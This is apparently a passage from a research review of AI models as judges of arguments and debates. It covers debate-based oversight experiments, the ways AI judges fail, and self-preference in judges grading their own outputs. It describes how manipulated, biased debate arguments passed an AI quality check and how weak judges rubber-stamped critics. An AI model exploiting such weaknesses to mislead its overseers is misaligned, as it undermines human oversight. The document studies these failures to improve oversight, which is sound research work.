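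The sample also has to resemble the speeches the filter will receive. A designer who checked Qwen only on the human experts' speeches would find its average scores close to the average human ratings and see no reason to change the cut-off. The filter would then reject most of the GPT-2 speeches, which people on average rated above 3.

### Style and length

The team also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two for each topic. Five strong AI judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all gave these speeches higher average scores than the human experts' speeches. The team took this as a sign that modern models may argue better than human experts. But nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so the result shows only that AI judges preferred them.

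A model's bias towards its own text can't be the whole explanation, since Claude and Llama come from different companies than GPT-4.1. Length is also an unlikely explanation, because the new speeches were limited to 600 words and those in the original set averaged 614.

Style could explain some of the gap between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts'. The experts spoke aloud and the judges read transcripts, while GPT-4.1 wrote neat paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. When the team analysed the judges' written explanations, coherence and clarity stood out as strengths of the GPT-4.1 speeches. Both are good qualities in a speech, but a filter that rewards them can favour a weak argument that is clearly presented over a strong one that rambles. Researchers could test how much style matters by having someone edit the experts' transcripts into clean prose without changing the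 arguments. If the gap disappeared, that would suggest style had caused most of it.

In experiments with shorter arguments, Radharapu and colleagues found that AI judges gave weight to presentation as well as reasoning. They limited each answer to 100 words because AI judges tend to favour longer ones. When they replaced the answers with a bare "yes" or "no", GPT-4o gave very low scores. A preference for more text is partly reasonable, because a longer argument may contain more evidence. A clearer test of bias is to add sentences that repeat what the argument already says and see whether its score rises.

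Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* that an argument's length and its position in a debate influenced how AI judges ranked it. More detailed instructions, such as worked examples, reduced both effects.

### Rankings compared with formal scores

One experiment compared AI rankings with the output of a formula called QuAD, rather than with human ratings. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, read 19 short debates from the website DebatePedia and the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models saw the arguments in order, without labels showing which ones supported or attacked others. QuAD, a forerunner of DF-QuAD, had access to those links, and every argument started with a base score of 0.5.

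These are the average values of Kendall's tau between the two rankings:

| Instructions to the model | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the arguments | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The same, with three example rankings | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Reason step by step about the links first | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Reason step by step, with three worked examples | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.09 means the model and the formula put about 55% of pairs in the same order, barely better than guessing. At 0.42, they agree on 71%. The models did worse on longer debates. With worked examples, tau was 0.35 for the act with 11 arguments, but 0.25 for the act with 39 and 0.19 for the act with 33.

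A low tau here doesn't necessarily mean the model judged the arguments badly. Since all base scores are equal, QuAD scores depend only on how the arguments are linked, not on their content. A foolish argument that nobody answers keeps its score of 0.5, while an excellent one that attracts a single foolish objection falls to 0.25. The models were told to consider logical strength as well as the links, so a model that recognised the objection as foolish and discounted it would have got a lower tau. The worked examples may have helped partly by showing the models how the formula scores arguments.

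The experiment is better evidence about whether a judge can follow a debate. The results suggest that these older models often lost track of which argument answered which, and a model that does so can't judge whether an objection has been met.

### Judges that agree with one another

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* tested AI judges on single replies in debates, which is closer to what a filter would do. Eight systems wrote 4,000 replies, and the competition's annotators decided whether each met four criteria based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Roughly, a reply should give the right amount of information (Quantity), be true and well supported (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner).

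The competition scored judges by F1, which combines precision P, the share of approved replies that met the criterion, with recall R, the share of replies meeting it that the judge approved:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The six leading models that DS@GT entered had average F1 scores between 0.51 and 0.64. The organisers' baseline judge scored 0.67 with a recall of 1.00 on every criterion, which a judge can achieve by approving everything.

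F1 is generous to a judge that approves everything, so losing to the baseline doesn't prove that the AI judges were useless. The Quality results are more damaging. If the baseline did approve everything, its precision of 0.24 means that 24% of all replies met the Quality criterion. From that figure and each judge's precision and recall, we can calculate how many failing replies it approved, here rounded to the nearest 5%:

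| AI judge | Precision | Replies meeting Quality that it approved | Failing replies that it approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 66% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 52% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | 36% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 31% | 50% |

Every judge approved replies that failed the Quality criterion at a higher rate than replies that met it. Keeping only the replies that any one judge approved would have lowered the share meeting the criterion from 24% to between 15% and 18%.

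The AI judges nevertheless agreed with one another, so a designer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted them. For most pairs of judges, scores on Quantity, Quality and Relation correlated at about 0.65 to 0.91. Agreement was especially high between models from the same company, averaging 0.844 for the two Claude models.

All six AI judges wrongly passed one reply on all four criteria. A user had argued that the Earth is not flat, and the debate system, which should have opposed the user, replied with more evidence that it is round. The annotators failed the reply on all four criteria because it defended the wrong side.

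The set-up may explain some of the disagreement about Quality. The AI judges' prompt contained the issue, the argument and the reply, but apparently not the evidence the debate system had retrieved, so the judges could not check the reply against it. The human annotators may also have used an unusually narrow standard. They passed 100% of the organisers' baseline replies on Quality but only 2% of GPT-4o's, and it is hard to believe that so few of GPT-4o's replies were true and well supported.

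### Expert judgments of research proposals

A research proposal is an argument that a project is worth doing, and judging one takes specialist knowledge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI judges share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. The benchmark has 92 pairs of experiment proposals, and a judge must pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only labels they reported strong confidence in.

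The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the labels 77% of the time. The benchmark leaves out pairs that researchers felt unsure about, so close calls are unlikely to explain the model's errors.

With 92 pairs, a judge that guessed at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's result is at the edge of that range.

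A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers and Fable 5 both had too little time. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might change the model's score and might also change the labels.

### Whether the judge is wrong or more discerning

When an AI judge gives an argument a lower score than people do, it may be wrong, or it may have detected a flaw that most raters missed. The GPT-2 speeches support the second explanation. One of them recommends that the state tax fuel if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel. A score of 1.5 seems fairer for such a speech than the human average for GPT-2 speeches, which was above 3.

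The Hebrew University and IBM team suggest that averaging 15 human ratings smooths out extreme opinions. This may explain why human scores for individual speeches vary less. It can't explain why the average for a group of speeches is almost two points higher, because averaging each speech's ratings first doesn't change the group average.

The flat-Earth reply supports the first explanation. It is obviously on the wrong side, so the judges had not found some subtle merit in it.

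For the research proposals, the figures themselves count against the idea that the model is simply a better judge than the experts. Suppose the model were always right. The labels would then be right only 60% of the time. If another expert were also right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, that expert would match the labels in

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of cases, far fewer than the estimated 77%. So either the experts are right more often than that, or they make many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are possible, because the experts have similar training and talked to one another before settling on their scores.

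Testing AI judges on arguments with known flaws would give better evidence. Researchers could make two copies of a sound argument, one with an invented statistic or a missing step and the other with only the wording changed. A discerning judge should score the flawed copy lower than the original and the reworded copy about the same. Having people rate the same copies would show whether the AI judge or the average human rater detects more of the flaws.

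When flaws weren't planted deliberately, experts can review the cases where AI and human ratings disagree, without knowing which rating came from the AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) used blinded experts to compare research ideas proposed by AI agents with papers that researchers went on to publish. The experts judged the AI proposals that matched no human work to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than equally unusual human papers, so different taste alone doesn't explain the gap between the AI proposals and the published papers. The experiment tested the models' own ideas, but the same design would work for their ratings.

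For research proposals, someone could also fund both projects in a sample of pairs and see which produces more, though this would be slow and expensive. A cheaper check is to give human raters more time and access to the evidence. If their scores move towards the AI judge's, the quick ratings probably caused the disagreement.

A designer can save expert time by having experts mainly review the arguments on which the AI judge and the human raters disagree. If they disagree on 40 of 200 arguments, reviewing those 40 is enough to find out whether the judge or the raters are right more often. The experts should still check some of the other 160, because both may have accepted a polished argument with a false premise.

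## AI and human verdicts on debates, and the confidence attached to them

Many debates concern questions with known answers, so researchers can count how many of a judge's verdicts are correct and check whether the judge's stated confidence helps to identify the correct ones. They can't check ratings of speeches this way, because nobody can say for certain what rating a speech deserves.

### People and AI judges on the same debates

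Carro and colleagues (2026) had 507 people and eight AI models judge statements about ten unfamiliar technologies. For each technology, the team wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. For example, judges had to choose whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and decided they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each judge chose a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate.

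The main result for people comes from 92 participants who each read one debate and judged it alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), because 19 switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser instead, a setup called consultancy, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. Before reading anything, the 92 debate readers were ten points less accurate than the consultancy group, so some of them may have guessed badly the first time. Two more groups, totaling 232 people, read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is a smaller gain but has much stronger evidence behind it. In total, 58 people switched to the true statement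 and 25 switched away from it.

Another 89 people read a debate and then judged a different pair of statements about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who judged the statements in the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. It may, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so accuracy could be much lower on related questions.

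The AI judges read the same debates, each in both speaking orders. The p-values here are corrected for multiple comparisons:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
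| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Some of the small models seem to have responded more to the order of the arguments than to their content. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

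### Why the starting points matter

These results don't establish that debate helps people more than it helps AI judges, because the people started below 50% and the AI judges started far above it. If every judge had ignored the debate and flipped a coin, the 92 people would have improved from 41.3% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4 would have fallen from 85.3% to 50%.

The comparison also depends on how we measure the gain. GPT-5.2 gained about a third as many percentage points as the 92 people, but its error rate fell by a larger proportion. It went from 15.2% of verdicts to 9.6%, a 37% reduction, while the people's error rate went from 58.7% to 42.4%, a 28% reduction. Neither measure is clearly fairer, because the few questions GPT-5.2 got wrong at the start may have been unusually hard.

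The AI judges probably had such high starting scores because they had seen the facts in training. A designer who only wants correct answers to these questions could ask GPT-5.2 or Gemini and skip the debate. Debate is supposed to help with questions the judge can't answer alone, and the high starting scores mean there were few of those to test.

Earlier experiments avoided this problem by hiding information from the judges. Khan and colleagues' judges had not read the story being debated, so they began close to 50%, and debate helped both people and AI judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better when it supplies facts the judge lacks than when it has to change the judge's mind. That would explain the different results for AI judges, although the two experiments also used different models and questions.

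### People's confidence as a guide to their verdicts

People's confidence after a debate helped identify correct verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a confidence threshold of 85 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, and the discarded verdicts were right only about 56% of the time. A threshold of 75 achieved most of the improvement, with an accuracy of 74.0%.

The strictest threshold kept only about 60 verdicts, so the true accuracy at that level could plausibly be from 64% to 86%. The ranking seems useful, but the accuracy estimate is too imprecise for a designer to rely on heavily.

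The confidence numbers themselves were too high, and they rose whether or not the judges became more accurate:

| What people did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Discussed a debate with other people after reading it | 63.0% | 62.2% | 65.8 | 71.1 |

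Consulting a single adviser raised judges' confidence the most but did not improve their accuracy. Discussion with other judges had a similar but smaller effect. A filter with a fixed confidence threshold would therefore pass more verdicts after a consultancy than after a debate, even though the consultancy verdicts would be less accurate.

Readers who started with a false belief were also about as confident as the others, although they were right less often. Of the 92 debate readers, 45 began with a false belief about the technology in general, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. After the debate, they were right 44.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 69.6. The other 47 were right 70.2% of the time, with an average confidence of 66.2.

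*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* examines calibration more closely, using a topic on which people have strong opinions. The researchers recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The participants judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. There were 448 sessions of each kind. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

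The Brier score (lower is better) improved after debate and got much worse after consultancy. Some of that change comes from accuracy alone, so the last column gives the score people would have had if they had always stated their group's accuracy as their confidence (for example, 70.1% every time).

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from always stating the group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
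| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

Debate roughly halved the gap between the two scores, from 0.039 to 0.021, and consultancy more than tripled it. But even after a debate, participants would have scored better by giving the same number every time. Their confidence may still have ranked the verdicts usefully, but we can't determine that from the Brier score alone. Confidence was least reliable above 80%, where people were most overconfident, and a strict filter keeps the verdicts in that range.

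Consultancy did so much damage because consultants often persuaded judges of the wrong answer. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, judges kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Mainstream judges who started and ended a consultancy with the same wrong answer became about 20 points more confident on average, compared with 10 after a debate.

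The two groups of judges differed, however. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people may have been better at weighing arguments, and they also had practice from the consultancies. Their accuracy and Brier scores before the debates were close to those of the full group before the consultancies, so they didn't know more about the claims.

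It also matters when people report their confidence. Among people whose confidence before the debate was 40 or lower, 76.7% reached the right answer, compared with 70.7% of those who started at 70 or higher. Filtering out people with low initial confidence would have removed the more accurate of these two groups. Carro and colleagues similarly found that less confident people gained slightly more from debate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

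### AI judges with assigned beliefs

To give AI judges a starting point closer to that of people, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a general belief about the technology, which was true half the time and false half the time. This lowered the five larger models' accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%. After the debate, GPT-4o reached 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.1%, close to the human result. The accuracy of the other three changed by less than two percentage points.

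Small average changes in accuracy could hide large changes in opposite directions. After the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when it had been given a true belief, but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it had been given a false one. The debate pushed this judge further towards whatever it had been told, even though it read the same arguments in both cases.

It is hard to know what this shows about real beliefs. The judge had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have found the arguments unconvincing, or may have been following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

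In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 debates more accurately when it played one of the human participants. Each persona included that person's age, politics, education and answers to questions about the disease. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time without a persona and 77.3% with one, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew whom it was playing. The human participants were right 70.1% of the time.

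The personas made the judge more accurate but no better at imitating the person. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge in 66.1% of cases with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were independent. This is a reason not to use such a judge to predict which debates would mislead a particular group of people. It is also unclear why the personas raised accuracy, so this result needs repeating on other topics before anyone relies on it.

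Carro and colleagues also put AI judges with assigned beliefs into panels of three or seven and studied their confidence more closely. The judges' confidence mostly followed their assigned beliefs, and they were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that matched those beliefs. In a regression on agreement with the assigned belief and correctness, agreement added 10.0 points of confidence and correctness added 3.5.

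How well confidence predicts a correct verdict depends on whether the judge's belief is true, which a designer usually can't see. Among judges with a true belief, confidence had an AUROC of between 0.83 and 0.89 for predicting correct verdicts, where 0.5 is guessing. Among judges with a false belief, the AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.37. These judges were less confident in the few answers they got right than in their errors, so a filter that kept their most confident verdicts would have kept mainly errors.

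Confidence predicted which judges would change their answers in a discussion. After the debate, some panels discussed it for three rounds. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges who switched had an average confidence of 77.8 beforehand, compared with 80.8 for those who kept their answer.

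That didn't protect the correct answers. Minority judges with a true belief were more confident than those with a false one, but they gave way more often (29.3% of the time, compared with 21.1%). The difference is not significant after correction for multiple tests, so it is only weak evidence that errors spread more easily than truths in such panels. After the discussion, confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.48. In panels that mixed different models, it was still slightly informative, with AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.61.

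With seven judges, weighting votes by confidence gave the right verdict 62.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a simple majority. Weighting raised accuracy from 20.7% to 42.9% when most of the panel had a false belief, because a confident minority could outvote the rest, but lowered it from 91.9% to 81.3% when most had a true belief. The weighted vote had a similar advantage before the judges read the debate, so the debate didn't create it.

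When the larger models were not assigned beliefs, their average confidence was fairly close to their accuracy. After the debate, GPT-5.2 had an average confidence of 87.1 and was right 90.4% of the time. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 96.9 and 96.0%, and for Claude Sonnet 4 they were 84.7 and 79.0%. These averages can't show whether a judge is less confident when it is wrong.

### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

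Elasky and colleagues made the judge fallible by using problems that were hard for it, rather than by artificially assigning it a false belief. The problems came from programming contests and a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic running on the same model chose whether to agree with it. The judge, a weaker model from the same family, then decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

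Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its F1 for right solutions and for wrong ones. They chose this metric because judges in consultancy tend to approve whatever they are shown. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.38.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. It mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, reducing such approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points. In an update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems for three of the pairings. This table includes both sets of results, along with the judge's score when it saw only the solution:

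| Debater and judge | Problems | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
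| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues explain the original split by saying that debate succeeds under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims itself. According to reviews of the transcripts, the judge in the three successful pairings did some checking of its own in 91% to 100% of its correct verdicts on debates. In the other two pairings, the figures were 31% for gpt-oss and 53% for the small Qwen judge. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time in consultancy, so having a critic seems to have made it check less often.

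Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The team describes the explanation as a hypothesis that needs testing on more pairings.

The choice of baseline looks more important in the mathematics results. gpt-oss did better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than when it saw the solution alone. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only reversed that effect. For the larger Qwen pair, debate led consultancy by 0.155 on mathematics but led the solution alone by only 0.049.

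The update also casts doubt on how much the checking achieves. On the code problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time, despite instructions to work independently. The same judge's 98% checking rate does not rule this out, because it covers only correct verdicts and so omits every case in which the judge followed a mistaken critic. Some of the fall in recall is unsurprising, however, because the problems the critic gets wrong are likely to be harder for the judge too.

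A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly. If half of all solutions are right, a judge that approves a random 50% of them has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one that approves a random 90% has about 0.40, though neither can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting ordinary accuracy, which debate raised by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Claude Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. The choice of metric therefore doesn't account for the main result.

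These gains may not carry over to debates in which the system assigns the sides, as in the experiment on unfamiliar technologies. A critic that is free to agree gives its own opinion, so a judge can do better by copying a critic that is usually right. When each statement must have a debater defending it, the side a debater takes carries no information, and the judge must rely on the arguments alone. Copying would also explain why later rounds added so little in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

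### Biased arguments that passed a quality check

Having an AI model screen debates for quality first might protect human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested human judges on debates that had passed such a check. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, and one of the two suspects was guilty. Both debaters had access to the whole story and were told not to invent facts.

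For each of four stories, the team produced one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side's arguments exploited a known bias in human judgment. The manipulated side relied on the first information presented (anchoring), used logical fallacies, added professional-sounding jargon or spoke longer. Half the versions helped the side accusing the culprit and half the side accusing an innocent suspect. An AI judge graded every debate with a rubric adapted from debating competitions. If either side failed, the system rewrote the debate until both passed.

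Each of 369 people read one debate and named a culprit. They chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when the first speaker had the manipulated arguments, and 50% when the second speaker did. Liu and colleagues estimate that manipulating the style of the arguments shifted about one verdict in twelve towards the side that used it (8.6 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

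The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was individually statistically significant, so the experiment can't show which technique is most dangerous. The length result is also hard to interpret as bias because the longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason.

The AI check passed these arguments even though some contained deliberate fallacies. An overall grade may therefore be an unreliable safeguard, since both sides of a debate can meet a reasonable standard while the debate still unfairly favours one of them. AI judges may still be able to detect such manipulation. A fairer test would have a model compare each manipulated debate with the ordinary version of the same story and identify which side had gained an advantage.

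The size of the effect may not be typical either. Liu and colleagues also showed the debates to six AI models acting as participants, and kept a manipulated version only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6-point effect was therefore measured on arguments that had already swayed an AI judge. The result is still relevant to debate systems, because a debater that tests its arguments on an AI judge would select them in a similar way.

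People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the biased side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased.

Judges also did much better when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, at 63% compared with 41%. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, each story had a fixed order, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and the pair with the higher score may have been easier to solve.

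Of the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Directing judges towards such evidence might therefore help more than grading the debate in advance. Testing this would require an experiment, because the physical evidence may have been more decisive in some stories than in others.

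## When the same model writes and grades an argument

Letting one model both write and grade arguments saves money, but it can distort the scores. The model may favour its own text or overlook the errors it made while writing it. Like other AI judges, it may also give the same text different scores on different occasions. A designer needs to know which problem is occurring, because the remedies differ.

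### What counts as self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than that output deserves. A model may also give its own arguments higher scores because they are better, so comparing the scores it gives itself with those it gives others isn't enough to show self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) made this kind of comparison with summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 out of 5 and Claude 2's summary 2.0, Claude's summary received a relative score of 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4. A score below 0.5 could mean that GPT-4 was biased or that it had written the better summary.

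Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to separate these explanations by adding reference judges. Two models answer the same question, and one of them picks the better answer. Three other models also pick, and their majority verdict stands in for true quality. The measure is

self-preference = share of comparisons the judge awards to itself − share the reference judges award to it

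For example, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0%. The reference judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen's self-preference is −2.2 points and Llama's is +4.5. Without the reference judges, Qwen would appear to favour its own answers slightly.

Chen and colleagues justify the subtraction with a simple model. Let δ be how much better the judge's own answer is than its rival's, and let b be the judge's bias. The judge picks its own answer with probability sig(δ + b), and an unbiased judge would pick it with probability sig(δ), where sig(u) is again 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). If the two answers are equally good and b is 0.5, the subtraction gives 62% − 50% = 12 points. If δ is 3, the same bias raises the probability by only 2 points, from 95% to 97%. The measure therefore understates bias when one model is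 much better than the other.

Comparing a model's grades with those of reference judges can also make poor judgment look like bias. In a sample of 100 questions, the reference judges preferred the answers of Llama 3.1 70B to those of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B 66% of the time. If the smaller model chose at random, it would prefer its own answers 50% of the time instead of 34%, and would appear to have a self-preference of 16 points. Chen and colleagues found that small models are the most biased, measuring a self-preference of 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion, but some of that gap is probably due to poor judgment.

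The reference judges make mistakes too. On those 100 questions, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 54% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.43.

### Comparing an author with outside judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference with rankings. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Every model then judged all eight answers to each question, in random order and without the authors' names, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 8. For each answer,

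answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the author

A positive number means the model that wrote the answer ranked it closer to first than the other models did. Because all the models rank the same answer, how well a model writes does not raise or lower its number.

On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions too high by this measure (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The last column below gives each model's figure. The other two columns follow from that figure and from how often the model ranked its own answer above a rival's.

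| Model | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

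Poor judgment can't explain why all eight models moved their own answers up. A judge that struggles to tell answers apart tends to place them all nearer the middle, which would raise the weak Qwen answers but lower Claude Opus 5's.

The outside judges may be wrong about medicine, and Ansari and colleagues are still having doctors check the answers, so any one model could be right to rank itself higher than the others do. But the eight models can't all be right, because the true ranks for any question must add up to 36, and the average ranks the models gave themselves add up to about 27.

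The measure is less useful for comparing models. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second, so those answers could rise only about one position, and they rose nearly that much. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers could rise much further.

A model can also score its own answers harshly and still rank them highly. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges gave them, yet it ranked itself above 93.7% of its rivals. Presumably it scores everyone harshly. A filter that used Terra's scores with a fixed threshold could reject many of Terra's own answers, but a system that asked Terra to pick the best of the eight answers would usually get Terra's.

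### Hidden names and false labels

Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias. Ansari and colleagues repeated the judging on 200 questions with each answer's author named, and answer rank bias was 1.15, compared with 1.24 for the same questions without names. So the models must have been responding to something in the answers themselves.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using text the models had not written. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 sentences from a list of 200 that described possible events, characters, settings and styles for a story. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

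Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average, but much of the difference reflected the quality of those selections. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After allowing for the quality of each model's selections and the harshness of each judge, Chae and colleagues estimated self-preference at 0.18 points. The estimate fell to 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they left out two judges that had each put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Self-preference still varied between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points in a version of the analysis that allowed it to differ.

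In a second experiment, the judges read a label that described a selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when the label attributed them to the judge, regardless of which model had made them, and all ten judges showed this effect. Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect with research proposals, which judges scored from 1 to 10. Telling a judge that a proposal was its own raised the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

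The two studies' findings on labels may differ because they used different labels. Ansari and colleagues showed names such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", and a model may not be able to identify its own name. Chae and colleagues told the judge outright which argument was its own.

The disagreement about unlabelled text matters more for debate, and differences in the materials could explain it. A medical answer has its author's style, which a list of ready-made sentences lacks. Medical answers also make factual claims, so a model that believes a certain drug is the best treatment will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging, even if it has no preference for its own writing. The tasks also differed. The medical judges ranked eight answers side by side, which may bring out preferences too small to change the scores of answers judged separately.

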